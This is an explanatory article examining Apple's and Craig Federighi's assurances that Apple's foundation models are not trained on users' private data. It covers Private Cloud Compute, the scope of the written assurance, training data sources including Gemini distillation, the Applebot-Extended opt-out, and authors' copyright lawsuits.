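# Craig Federighi and Apple's assurance that its AI models are not trained on users' private data

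## What has Federighi said about users' data and AI training?

Craig Federighi, Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, oversees iOS and macOS. In June 2024, he helped present Apple Intelligence at the company's Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). This set of generative AI features can rewrite text, summarise notifications, make images and let Siri draw on a person's own messages, mail and calendar. The features use what Apple calls its foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Apple stated in writing that it did not train these models on its users' private personal data or interactions. Federighi became the main public voice of Apple's wider privacy case, but he has seldom talked about training, with the clear exception of a September 2024 interview. Nearly all his other statements about privacy concern what happens to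 a request while Apple's systems answer it.

### Training a model and processing a request

To train a model, developers run a very large number of examples through it and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves, so the examples affect the version that everyone later uses. Processing a request, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model on one person's question without changing those numbers. If a woman asks her iPhone when her mother's flight lands, the model has to process her mother's email to answer, but it does not have to be trained on the email, and the system can discard the text afterward.

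In practice, a company trains only on requests it has kept. TechYes (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic use people's chats for training by default. A promise not to store a request is therefore, indirectly, a promise not to train on it, but it doesn't cover other data. A company could delete every AI query within a second and still train on photo libraries, or on recordings it had gathered some other way.

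Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for requests too demanding for the device. The iPhone first checks whether it can handle a request itself. If not, it sends only the data relevant to the task to servers that run on Apple's own chips, which return an answer and keep none of the data. Outside experts can inspect the server software, and the phone will not send data to a server whose software Apple has not publicly logged. In a Wired interview quoted in MacStories' *Craig Federighi on Apple's Private Cloud Compute Architecture*, Federighi explained that Apple needed a new approach because the usual end-to-end encryption prevents a server from reading the data, but a language model must read the data to work on it. Apple therefore sealed the processing inside what he called a "privacy bubble" with the user's phone.

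All of this governs how Apple processes requests. A researcher who examines the server software can test whether it discards requests, but can't learn from it what data Apple used to train the model months earlier.

### The launch in June 2024

In Apple's official transcript of the 10 June keynote, the speaker tells viewers that they should not have to hand over their lives to be "warehoused and analyzed in someone's AI cloud". He adds that data sent to Private Cloud Compute is "never stored or made accessible to Apple" and is used only to fulfil the request. Constellation Research attributes the Private Cloud Compute passage to Federighi by name. The passage discusses only how data is processed. Converge Digest's *Apple powers Private Cloud Compute with its own servers* (2024) reported that he also ruled out training on user data, but the passage in the transcript contains no such line.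 The report most likely merged his speech with the written assurance, which Apple published the same day.

Later that day Federighi spoke to the press with John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of machine learning and AI strategy, in a session hosted by the YouTuber iJustine. According to AppleInsider, Giannandrea answered the question about training data, and Federighi spoke about Private Cloud Compute. TechRadar's *"It is very early innings here," says Apple's Craig Federighi* (2024) and Heise also attribute the training answer to Giannandrea. MacStories' *Interview Roundup* instead reports that Federighi said the image models learned from the "open web" and that publishers could opt out. Nobody recorded the event, so both men may have discussed the subject. The disputed remarks concern web pages and publishers, not Apple customers' data. Federighi said of customers' data that nobody, including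 Apple, could access "the data used to process your request".

He said much the same to the journalist Michael Grothaus in an interview in Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's top software engineer on AI*. He argued that other AI services offered limited guarantees, "if you can call them that", and that Apple had wanted "an entirely different bar". He said personal information would stay under the user's control and no one at Apple would see it, even while an Apple data centre processed the request. This, too, is a claim about processing. His complaint about other services' "data handling practices" could include training, but he did not say so explicitly.

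Training came up more directly the next evening, at a live recording of John Gruber's podcast, The Talk Show's *Live From WWDC 2024* (2024). Gruber asked whether programmers who used Apple's new coding tools could trust the company not to train on their code. The answer was "we don't use any of our users data to train Apple Foundation models", which is broader than anything Apple put in writing because it covers all user data, private or not. The speaker was probably Giannandrea, not Federighi. The machine-made transcript has no speaker names, but a few answers later Gruber turns to a question "very specifically for you, Craig", which suggests that he had been talking to Giannandrea. Federighi was on stage, and the transcript shows no correction from him.

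A few minutes later, Federighi himself brought up training, as something that other companies do. He said that people who ask a model to revise an email or repair some code do not mean for confidential material to "leak into someone else's training set". Gruber credits the surrounding explanation to "Craig" in his next question, so the attribution is fairly safe. Although the concern Federighi raised was about training, the solution he then described, Private Cloud Compute, is a system for processing data, on which even the operator cannot see the data used for inference.

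### The direct statement of September 2024

When Apple launched the iPhone 16 that September, Federighi gave another round of interviews, in which he mostly repeated earlier points. EFTM's *Apple's Craig Federighi Talks AI and Privacy* (2024) quotes him telling Trevor Long, who attended the launch as a guest of Apple Australia, that Private Cloud Compute kept "the same bar of privacy as your phone". AppleInsider's *Craig Federighi talks about the challenges behind keeping Apple Intelligence private* reported his remark to Wired that the goal was to extend the guarantees of on-device processing to the cloud. Both statements concern how Apple processes users' data, not whether it trains models on that data.

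Speaking to Griffin for an interview with The Independent, in *Apple Intelligence*, Federighi recalled that people had questioned for years how Apple could compete in machine learning, which depends on data, while refusing to exploit its customers' data. He said that it might be harder but that there were principled ways to do it. For example, a developer can teach a model to recognise trees by commissioning pictures or acquiring public ones, rather than taking customers' photos. He said Apple never wanted to take what people keep in their photo libraries, messages, emails and notes and "think that's ours to be used for our purposes", and that it did not need to.

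This statement is clearly about training, and Federighi made it himself in an on-the-record interview. It is broader than the written assurance in one respect, because he was defending Apple's approach to machine learning in general, going back to the years before generative AI, and not only its foundation models. It is narrower in another, because everything he listed is something that people store. He did not mention what they say to Siri or type into a writing tool, which the written assurance covers as "user interactions".

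Federighi's argument combines a principle, that customers' data does not belong to Apple, with a factual judgement, that Apple can build good models without it. If that judgement changed, Apple could still keep to the principle by asking for permission. Since 14 September 2026, iOS 27 has asked users to share their Siri audio and text to improve the foundation models. This is consistent with what he told Griffin, but a reader in 2024 would hardly have expected it from "we don't need to".

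Journalists continued to attribute the assurance to the company. Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* (December 2024) did so, and noted that Apple, like its competitors, shared little detail about where its training data came from.

### From June 2025 to June 2026

At the 2025 conference, Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, dismissed the idea of a "bolted-on" chatbot. Reporters were still recalling the remark a year later, but it was about product design rather than data.

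Apple unveiled a rebuilt Siri at its June 2026 conference, where Federighi spoke more sharply about privacy than before. He said in the keynote that some companies seemed to be pursuing "AI for the sake of AI" without regard for the people it should serve. According to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026), he called privacy "non-negotiable" and said that Apple used data only to carry out the user's request. A keynote slide listed the same points about storage and use, and included a statement that independent experts could verify them.

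The press briefing that followed on 8 June dealt largely with Google, whose Gemini technology had gone into Apple's new models. *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) lists the others on stage as Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri, and the software executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes. Federighi again spoke about processing. He said that Apple used none of the models Google offers its own customers, and he said of people's requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone." *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026), published by Bloomberg, reports both remarks.

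The claim now covered more than it had in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the company was extending Private Cloud Compute to data centres it did not own, running some workloads on Google Cloud in a collaboration with Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, judged that until outsiders could inspect this arrangement, users largely had to take Apple's word that it was safe. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told him that few consumers could examine such code, but that publishing specifications at least let others check the company's claims.

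"Never stored" was also too broad if taken to cover everything people say to Siri. Apple already had a setting that let users agree to share recordings to improve Siri and Dictation, as shown by press reports that Tsai (2026) collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* when the iOS 27 request appeared. Federighi was describing how Private Cloud Compute handles a request, and his sentence is a fair summary of that part of Apple's design.

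### What the written assurance covers

Apart from one interview, the claim about training comes from Apple's documents. Apple (2024) first made it in a technical overview of the new models, writing that it made no use of "our users' private personal data or user interactions when training our foundation models". The sentence appears twice in the overview, with "do not use" in a list of principles and "never use" in the description of how Apple trained the models. Apple (2025) repeated the "do not" version for the next generation, and Apple used it again for the June 2026 models. The difference matters little, because both versions describe a present practice and neither commits Apple for future models.

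The sentence is short and Apple did not define its terms there, so what it covers depends on how one reads them.

"Users" most naturally means people who use Apple's products in the ordinary way. It cannot easily include every iPhone owner in every setting. Apple's disclosure about its training datasets lists "data obtained through user studies", and the account of the 2026 models mentions dedicated studies. Participants in these studies may well be Apple customers. The disclosure and the assurance are compatible if participants supply their data as research volunteers, outside their everyday use of a phone.

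The word "private" in "private personal data" matters because plenty of personal information is public. Apple trains on web pages, and in the same sentence as the "never use" wording it reports filtering out social security and credit card numbers that appear on the open internet. It would not need this filter if its web data contained nothing personal. Apple can therefore train on a customer's public blog post without breaching the assurance, but not on the same words in a private note. Apple adds on its support page on the subject that its crawler avoids sites that require a login. It is less clear whether the assurance covers private material from which Apple has removed the name and other identifying details, since one can argue that this material is no longer "personal".

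"User interactions" is the broadest of the four terms. No adjective limits it, so asking Siri for the weather should count even though the request discloses almost nothing about the person. On a plain reading, the term covers what people say and type to the system, and probably also how they respond to its output, such as by accepting or rejecting a suggested rewrite. It also covers interactions with names removed, which the other phrase could leave out. The iOS 27 request is hardest to reconcile with this part of the sentence.

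The term "foundation models" narrows the assurance. Apple had more than 200 machine learning models on the iPhone before Apple Intelligence, for jobs such as detecting a car crash, and the assurance does not mention them. At Gruber's event, one of the executives pointed out that even some of the new features of 2024, such as the tool that tidies handwriting, did not run on the foundation models. Siri and Dictation are the most important case. According to the reports in Tsai's collection, Apple used shared recordings to improve both before iOS 27, which would not contradict an assurance about foundation models.

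The same question arises with adapters, small add-on modules that Apple trains for one job, such as summarising email, without changing the underlying foundation model's parameters. A strict reading of an assurance about the foundation model could therefore exclude adapters. Nothing suggests that Apple exploited this, and it reported training the summarisation adapter on synthetic summaries written by a larger model. But a reader who wants the assurance to cover everything in Apple Intelligence has to assume that it includes adapters.

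The word "our" also limits the assurance to Apple's own models. Users can choose to pass a request to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and under its agreement with Apple, OpenAI must not store that request. According to Axios, people who sign in with their own ChatGPT account come under OpenAI's policies instead. The phrase "when training" does not cover testing. Apple evaluated the 2024 models on what it called real-world prompts, and gave no source for them. Test prompts do not change a model's parameters, but they help developers decide which version to release.

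## What were Apple's models trained on instead?

Much of the data came from public web pages. Apple added licensed publications, open-source code, mathematical text, public datasets, and training examples written by people or generated by other models. For the 2026 models, it also used purchased data, material from studies, and the outputs of Google's Gemini models. Apple published long technical reports on its 2024 and 2025 models, but it has described the 2026 models' training data in only one paragraph.

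### The 2024 models

Apple named only licensed data and crawled web pages as sources when it introduced the models in June 2024. A fuller account, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024), followed on 29 July. It describes two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that runs on the device, and a larger one for Private Cloud Compute.

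Besides the general assurance, the paper contains three more specific statements about user data. Apple wrote that "no private Apple user data" went into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Later in the paper, it omitted the word "private" and described a "strict data policy" that keeps out all Apple user data. This is as broad as the answer given at Gruber's event, but it applies only to pre-training. In post-training, the shorter phase that teaches a model to follow instructions, Apple left "any personal data stored by users with Apple" out of its example conversations. That phrase clearly covers photos and mail, but less clearly covers questions put to Siri, which the general assurance does exclude from training.

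Apple's crawler, Applebot, collected web pages in bulk. Apple also licensed "a limited amount" of material from publishers, which it valued for its quality and long documents. The code came from GitHub projects with permissive licences, most of it in 14 common programming languages. For mathematics, Apple took about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of questions and answers from 20 websites, and another 14 billion tokens from forums, blogs, tutorials and seminars. It also selected public datasets whose licences allowed training.

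Pre-training had three stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 6.3 trillion | Bulk web pages, code, mathematics, public datasets |
| Continued | 1 trillion | More code and mathematics, less bulk web text, plus licensed data |
| Context lengthening | 100 billion | The same mixture in longer passages, plus synthetic questions and answers |

Apple therefore used the licensed material only in about the last 15 per cent of the tokens, alongside other sources. It gave no breakdown by source, so outsiders can't work out what share came from the web.

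The on-device model also learned from another model. Apple started with a 6.4-billion-parameter model, pruned it, and trained what remained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the training target gave a weight of 0.9 to the teacher's top prediction and 0.1 to the token that actually came next in the text. The teacher in 2024 was apparently Apple's own model, but two years later Apple used Google's models in a similar role.

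Apple filtered the web pages in this order:

1. It excluded pages containing profanity and removed certain categories of personal identifiers.
2. It extracted the main text of each page, using Safari's reader mode and a program called Boilerpipe.
3. It filtered out unsafe and profane text, using fixed rules and classifiers (models that sort text into categories).
4. It removed near-duplicates across the whole collection by comparing short runs of text.
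5. It removed low-quality text, again with rules and classifiers.
6. It discarded any document that shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with one of 811 benchmark tests, unless the run was so common that it was probably an ordinary phrase. Without this step, a model could score well on a test by remembering the answers.

Only the first step is meant to protect people who appear on web pages. De-duplication also helps, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of what developers disclose about their training data, cites experiments in which de-duplication reduced the amount of training text that models repeated.

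For post-training, Apple combined human and synthetic examples. People provided sample conversations and judged which of two answers was better. Models rewrote existing mathematics problems into new and harder ones. They also generated programming exercises on 71 topics, along with tests and candidate solutions. Apple ran the solutions against the tests and kept about 12,000 exercises. Apple also trained the on-device model on more than a million answers produced by a group of its best models.

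The training material closest to private correspondence went into the adapter that summarises emails, messages and notifications. A model wrote the summaries, but the texts it summarised came from public datasets, outside vendors and what Apple called "internally generated and submitted examples". Apple anonymised the vendor and internal material "to remove the user information", which suggests that some of it came from real people. The internal examples may have come from employees. Apple did not explain where the vendors got theirs. This is consistent with Apple's assurance, because Apple could have trained on real people's messages without taking them from its customers' devices or accounts.

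### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Apple's second technical report, released on 17 July 2025, describes a much larger collection, with a crawl covering hundreds of billions of pages (Apple, 2025). Applebot could load a page fully, run its scripts and simulate a visitor's actions, so it reached text that a simpler crawler would miss. The server model trained on 13.4 trillion tokens, about twice as many as in the core stage a year earlier, and the on-device model trained on about 14 trillion. Apple also relaxed some fixed filtering rules that had been removing good text, and relied more on models to judge quality. It did not report relaxing the filters for personal identifiers.

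Apple mainly added images. It gathered more than 10 billion pairs of images and alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures. It kept another 550 million images together with the text around them and generated over 5 billion synthetic captions. To teach the models to read text in pictures, it used posters, menus, shop signs, notebooks and handwriting. According to the report, Apple also used licensed books to train the models on long passages.

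For the third generation, Apple listed public information, data "licensed or purchased from third parties", open-sourced data, data from "dedicated studies", and synthetic data. The general lists of sources in its earlier reports do not include purchased data or studies, although its January 2026 disclosure had already mentioned both. Apple did not explain in either document who took part in the studies, what they provided or what they agreed to.

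Apple's assurance does not distinguish between private data taken from its own products and private data bought from other companies. If a company sold Apple a dataset that included iPhone owners' private messages, those messages would still be the private data of Apple's users. There is no evidence that Apple bought such data, but it has not named the sellers or described the contents of the datasets it did buy.

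The new models also process speech. Apple uses AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of its two on-device models, for more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. It did not say where it got the recordings used to train these abilities. Plausible sources include studies, purchases, and licensed or public recordings.

Apple promised more detail in a technical report "later this summer", but searches of the web, news sites and preprint servers had found no such report by early December 2026. In late October, Simon (2026) noted in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had not published a model card (a developer's description of a model and how it was made) for AFM 3 Core Advanced. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the model's specific training data and methods as undisclosed.

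Apple may still use the filters and limits on licensed data that it described in 2024, but it has not confirmed this, so those details can't fill the gap. Islam and Zaman applied the same rule in their audit, giving a new model no credit for an older model's documentation unless the developer stated that it still applied. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, they found that disclosure fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Their sample includes only models with openly available weights, which excludes Apple's Foundation Models, but Apple's 2026 post fits the most common outcome, a fall in disclosure.

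In its disclosure of 1 January 2026, Apple said it has collected text for training since 2018 and images since 2020, and began using each for generative AI in the same year. The collection began about six years before Apple Intelligence, and it continues. Other parts of the disclosure are too vague to be of much use. Apple put the total at "trillions of individual data points" but did not define a data point clearly enough for readers to compare the figure with the token counts. It named no dataset, publisher or seller and gave no size for any source. It mentioned audio among its data but did not say when it began collecting it.

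### Personal information on public pages

Apple's filters reduce the personal information in the web data, but they cannot be expected to remove all of it. Software can recognise the social security and credit card numbers that Apple gives as examples by their regular formats, but there is no such format for a blogger's account of her divorce or a forum post in which someone gives his name, town and employer. Apple has not published a full list of what it filters out, so it is unclear whether it tries to remove names or addresses.

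Images can also bring personal information into the training data, because alt text can name the person in a photograph. Apple put its crawled images through "compliance filters" in 2025, but did not explain what these removed.

Apple also says it does not try to identify or profile individuals from public web data. This meaningfully limits how the company uses the data, but it does not prevent a model from memorising passages. Islam and Zaman cite research from 2021 that recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from a language model's outputs. That research was on other models and does not show whether Apple's would reveal anything similar.

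Apple lets people object to the crawling of web addresses that contain personal data, "for example, your blog", for training generative models. This could help someone who appears on a site she doesn't run, since only the site's operator can change its robots.txt file. But she has to know that the page exists, and the same details may appear at many other addresses. Apple mentions only crawling, and doesn't explain in the disclosure whether it deletes copies it has already collected or what an objection means for models it has already trained. Removing a single page's influence from a trained model is difficult because training spreads that influence across billions of parameters.

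### Google's part in the 2026 models

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June, Apple instead described the five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

Subramanya, the AI vice president, was more specific at the June press briefing. He said Apple had trained four of the models on "proprietary data" with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, and had refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, which quotes him, interprets this as distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Federighi's remark at the same briefing that Apple used none of the models Google offers its customers is compatible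 with this, because he was talking about which models answer people's requests, and the model that supplies the outputs for distillation is no longer needed after training.

The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most capable and the least clearly explained. Subramanya compared its quality to Google's frontier models, and according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, it has the strongest connection to Google. Subramanya's description of the training, as reported, covered only the other four models, but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models.

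According to Apple, all of the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them for different uses, but it did not specify who had trained that foundation. Read literally, the January statement suggests it could have been a Gemini model. Subramanya's account fits better with a model that Apple trained itself and then improved with Gemini's help.

The only outside evidence comes from Simon, who studied AFM 3 Core Advanced by observing how it ran on a Mac, without opening its files. He found that its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Apple's previous tokenizer had about 150,000 entries. This does not settle whether Apple started from a Google model. Apple would have inherited the vocabulary if it had, but it might also have adopted the vocabulary to make distillation easier, since a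 student model can copy a teacher's predictions more directly when both divide text the same way.

This matters for Apple's assurance because Google trained Gemini on its own data. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues write in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that Google stores chat histories and uses people's input to improve its models, and many of those people own iPhones. Google could train Gemini on an iPhone owner's conversation, and Apple could then train its own model on Gemini's outputs without using any data from Apple products.

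On its most natural reading, the assurance does not cover how a partner had already trained a different model. Apple wrote about "our users" and about what it does "when training our foundation models". It did not address a partner's training in the June post or in the reported remarks from the briefing. Gemini's outputs would presumably count as "synthetic data" in Apple's list of sources, which doesn't mention Google.

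The risk to any one person is probably small. A student model mostly learns a teacher's general knowledge and way of answering, and a detail from a single chat would have to persist through two rounds of training to reappear. But anyone who took Apple's 2024 assurance to mean that no customer's private conversations had shaped its models could not safely assume the same of the 2026 models.

### What outsiders can check

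Researchers can check a good deal about how Apple processes requests. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the parts of Private Cloud Compute that run on Macs and iPhones, and found a way to send their own questions to Apple's server model. They confirmed that the devices used the published protocol, but found flaws in how Apple's servers checked the digital tokens that authorise a request. One of these "one-time" tokens, for instance, worked between two and five times.

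The researchers found that the server model's answers did not depend on what the same user had asked before, and they found no change of model between December 2025 and early March 2026. These results are evidence against a system that continually learns from the requests it receives. They don't rule out a company keeping requests and training a later model on them. To prevent that, users depend on Apple's servers deleting the requests as designed.

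Apple publishes the programs that run on its servers but only some of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match. Willison (2026) quotes Apple's commitment to publish all the server programs for inspection, including those that run on Google Cloud.

Nobody outside Apple appears able to make a similar check of the training data, because Apple has not released its datasets. The finished model can't replace them, because its parameters contain no list of the texts it was trained on and, as Simon points out, Apple's licence forbids people to decompile or reverse-engineer its software.

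A proper audit would require access to the datasets and evidence that Apple trained the models only on them. A searchable index would be a more modest step. Islam and Zaman mention a method called Data Portraits, which helps outsiders check whether a training collection contains a particular text. Apple reported a "rigorous legal review" of every component of its 2024 pre-training data, but this was the company's own account. Apple doesn't mention an outside audit in either its January disclosure or its June post.

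Apple is not unusual in this. None of the 41 model releases that Islam and Zaman examined met their standard for giving outsiders access to the training data, but 14, all from open-source projects, met a separate standard for documenting the data well enough that others could reproduce it. Apple could do the same for its web pages, code and public datasets. Its contracts might prevent it from sharing the data it licensed or bought, and it would have to limit what it published about the people in its studies to protect their privacy.

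## Could publishers and authors refuse to have their work used?

Apple let website owners opt out of training, but only from June 2024, after it had trained its first models. Authors whose work Apple obtained in other ways had no comparable option, and several have sued.

### How the opt-out works

Before Applebot fetches a site's public pages, it checks robots.txt, a plain text file in which the owner tells crawlers where they may go. Apple uses the fetched pages for search in Siri, Spotlight and Safari, and may also train its foundation models on them. An owner who wants the search traffic but not the training adds two lines to the file:

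```
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The slash covers the whole site, and a folder name in its place would cover only that folder. Apple says in its guide for site owners that Applebot-Extended "does not crawl webpages" and only determines how the company uses what Applebot has fetched. Applebot therefore still visits the site and the pages can still appear in search, but Apple promises not to train on them.

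If the first line names Applebot instead, the crawler does not visit the site at all. Apple then collects no new pages from the site for training, but people also can't find the site through Apple's search.

Apple's third use for the pages is in Siri, which can draw facts from recent ones when it answers a general question. This isn't training, so the Applebot-Extended rule doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the owner has to add a "nosnippet" tag to each page.

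| Owner's choice | Apple search | Training | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disallow Applebot-Extended | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tag pages "nosnippet" | Title only | Yes | No |
| Disallow Applebot | No | No | No |

PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI* (2026) dates the control over AI answers to 8 June 2026. It also describes Apple's statement about training as new that day, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* (2025) quoted the same sentence in April 2025.

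A website owner who does nothing allows Apple to train on the site's content. If a robots.txt file has rules for Google's crawler but none for Applebot, Applebot follows Google's rules. PPC Land points out that this fallback doesn't extend to Applebot-Extended, so an owner who wants to opt out of training has to name it in the file.

Apple also states that Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or pages behind a paywall. Yet it offers publishers a label for paywalled pages that keeps them out of AI answers but not out of search. In the same guide, Apple tells publishers who want to refuse training to use Applebot-Extended as well. The label would have little purpose if Applebot never received paywalled text. Applebot probably receives it because some publishers show search crawlers the full article while asking human readers to pay. These publishers would be unwise to rely on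 their paywalls to keep articles out of training.

Robots.txt has no legal force of its own, so the system depends on Apple keeping its word. Site owners who block Applebot can check their server logs to see whether it still fetches pages. They can't check the Applebot-Extended rule this way, because it governs what Apple does with a page after fetching it.

### Pages collected before June 2024

Critics objected to the timing as soon as Apple announced the opt-out. Thurrott's *Apple Details How It Trains Its AI* argued that Applebot had already gathered what Apple needed without giving publishers a chance to refuse, adding, "You can't unwind that clock." heise online's *On thin copyright ice* said it was unclear which data Apple had already used and how much.

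In a court filing of 30 March, Apple (2026) admitted that Applebot had crawled the web since about 2015, that publishers could opt out of training from about June 2024, and that it had trained the first Apple Intelligence models, partly on Applebot's data, before describing them that July. Apple had been collecting text for training since 2018. Between then and the 2024 opt-out, website owners could have blocked Applebot completely, but they had little reason to, since Apple had presented it as a crawler for Siri and Spotlight.

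The objection is strongest for the 2024 models. For the next generation, Apple wrote that it gathered web data "while respecting the opt-outs", but did not say whether it had removed older copies of pages whose owners had since refused. The guide gives some reason to think Apple would remove them, because the rule concerns how Apple uses pages rather than whether it fetches them. Apple has made no explicit promise about pages it collected earlier, and PPC Land called the question unresolved in a late summer 2026 profile of Applebot. A new line in robots.txt does not affect a model Apple has already trained.

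The rule also applies only to what Applebot fetches. If someone else copied a page into a public dataset and Apple trained on that dataset, the owner's robots.txt file might make no difference.

Apple defends itself by pointing to its compliance with robots.txt, which it calls following "best practices for ethical web crawling". Because the rule for training is separate, publishers can keep their work out of Apple's models without disappearing from its search results. But they still have to find out about the rule and act on it.

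Apple also pays for some material. It confirmed in the court filing that it has a licence from the image library Shutterstock that covers machine learning, and that it has licensed data from publishers. Heise online reported in June 2024 that Apple had approached several major US publishers the year before, and that its chief executive, Tim Cook, had recently called licensing "really smart for some people". Apple told the court that it had communicated with Condé Nast, NBC News and the media company IAC about archives of news articles, but this does not confirm that any of the three signed a deal.

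These payments support Apple's claim to deal fairly with publishers, but they also help the authors suing Apple, who argue that a market for training licences exists and that Apple deprived them of income from it.

### Who blocked Apple

Robots.txt files are public, so anyone can count the sites that refuse. WIRED did this in August 2024, less than three months after the opt-out appeared. According to its findings, quoted by 9to5Mac (2024), the sites opting out included Facebook, Instagram, Tumblr and Craigslist, along with news publishers such as The Atlantic, the Financial Times, The New York Times, USA Today's network, Vox Media and WIRED's parent company, Condé Nast. WIRED checked prominent sites, so its findings do not show how common refusal was.

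That same month, Originality AI and Dark Visitors, two companies that track AI crawlers, each found that roughly 6 to 7 per cent of the high-traffic websites they checked blocked Applebot-Extended. The data journalist Ben Welsh checked 1,167 news sites that month, mostly American and in English, and found that 294 of them, about 25 per cent, blocked it. News publishers have more original text to protect than most popular sites, which probably explains much of the difference.

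In Welsh's survey, 53 per cent of the news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler and about 43 per cent blocked Google-Extended, Google's equivalent of Applebot-Extended. Fewer blocked Apple, perhaps because some publishers objected less to it, but more likely because many had not yet heard of the new rule. Others may have been negotiating. Condé Nast both blocked Apple's training and discussed its archives with Apple, so a block may be a bargaining position as well as a refusal.

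The 2024 figures are too old to show how many sites refuse today, but nobody appears to have published a newer count for Applebot-Extended, and PPC Land was still relying on them two years later. A new count of robots.txt files would also miss some refusals. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers, including Applebot, by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its service. Because this blocks the crawler itself, it could also keep those pages out of Apple's search.

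### YouTube subtitles and the Pile

A robots.txt file helps only people who control a website. A novelist can't edit the file of a site that pirates her book, and someone who posts videos on YouTube can't edit YouTube's. The main disputes over Apple's training data involve people in this position. None of their allegations, if proved, would by itself contradict Apple's assurance, which concerns users' private data, not published work.

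The first dispute began in July 2024, when journalists reported that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had used the Pile, a free dataset from the non-profit EleutherAI. The Pile contained subtitles from about 170,000 YouTube videos, reportedly without the creators' permission. Apple had named the dataset in its paper on OpenELM, a family of small language models it released to researchers in April 2024.

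According to heise online's *YouTube videos on AI training*, Apple replied that it had built OpenELM to contribute to research and that the model powered none of its AI features, including Apple Intelligence. Apple did not dispute that it had trained OpenELM on the Pile. Heise online took the reply as a denial that Apple had trained Apple Intelligence on the Pile, but OpenELM's absence from Apple's AI features does not show what data Apple used to train its other models. The report led to no known lawsuit against Apple over the subtitles.

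### The authors' lawsuits

The lawsuits over books also stemmed from OpenELM. On 5 September 2025, the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in federal court in northern California. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) explains that they linked Apple to Books3, a collection of pirated books, through RedPajama, a public dataset that Apple had disclosed training on. Until April 2024, the site that hosted RedPajama noted that the dataset included Books3.

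Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025) reported that the authors also suspected Applebot of reaching "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated books. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleged that Apple was keeping thousands of pirated books in a private library to train future models. They made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that plaintiffs have reason to suspect something but cannot yet prove it.

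On 9 October, two professors at the State University of New York, Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, filed a similar suit. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025) reports that they also accused Apple of using copies of e-books sold through its own books app. Of all the allegations, this one comes closest to the subject of the assurance, because it concerns material that Apple holds through its own services. But those books are supplied for sale by publishers and authors, and are not users' private data. The court later combined these two suits with a third.

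The combined case covers OpenELM and the Apple Foundation Models (AFM). In its March 2026 answer, Apple admitted that it had trained OpenELM on the "Books" part of RedPajama, and that RedPajama included a dataset sometimes known as Books3. It stressed that OpenELM was a non-commercial research model outside Apple Intelligence. It also admitted that the data for "certain AFM models" contained "books or portions thereof". This second admission matters more for Apple's products, but it does not show that those books were pirated, and Apple has reported using licensed books.

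Apple told the court that it lacked the knowledge to confirm or deny the claims about named datasets. Defendants often give this answer early in a case, but it fits poorly with the "rigorous legal review" that Apple reported for every component of its 2024 pre-training data.

Apple's main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, especially when the copier makes something new and does not harm the market for the original. Apple cited two 2025 rulings from the same district against authors suing Anthropic and Meta, and quoted the judge in the Anthropic case, who called such training "exceedingly transformative". But that judge also held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. The allegation that Apple keeps such a library could therefore survive even if the court accepts Apple's argument about training.

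Apple also repeated its assurance about users' data in the same filing. The authors are not challenging that assurance, so the court may never have to examine it.

The authors filed an amended complaint under seal on 2 November 2026. The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026) and Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026) reported in early December that the complaint now alleges that Apple bought and scanned printed books to train its models in a 2025 programme called "Project Borders". According to Entangled Text, the complaint also alleges that Apple found this cheaper than licensing e-books, and quotes an Apple engineer as saying that the company was building a repository of all the world's printed information. Apple has asked the court to keep the number of scans secret.

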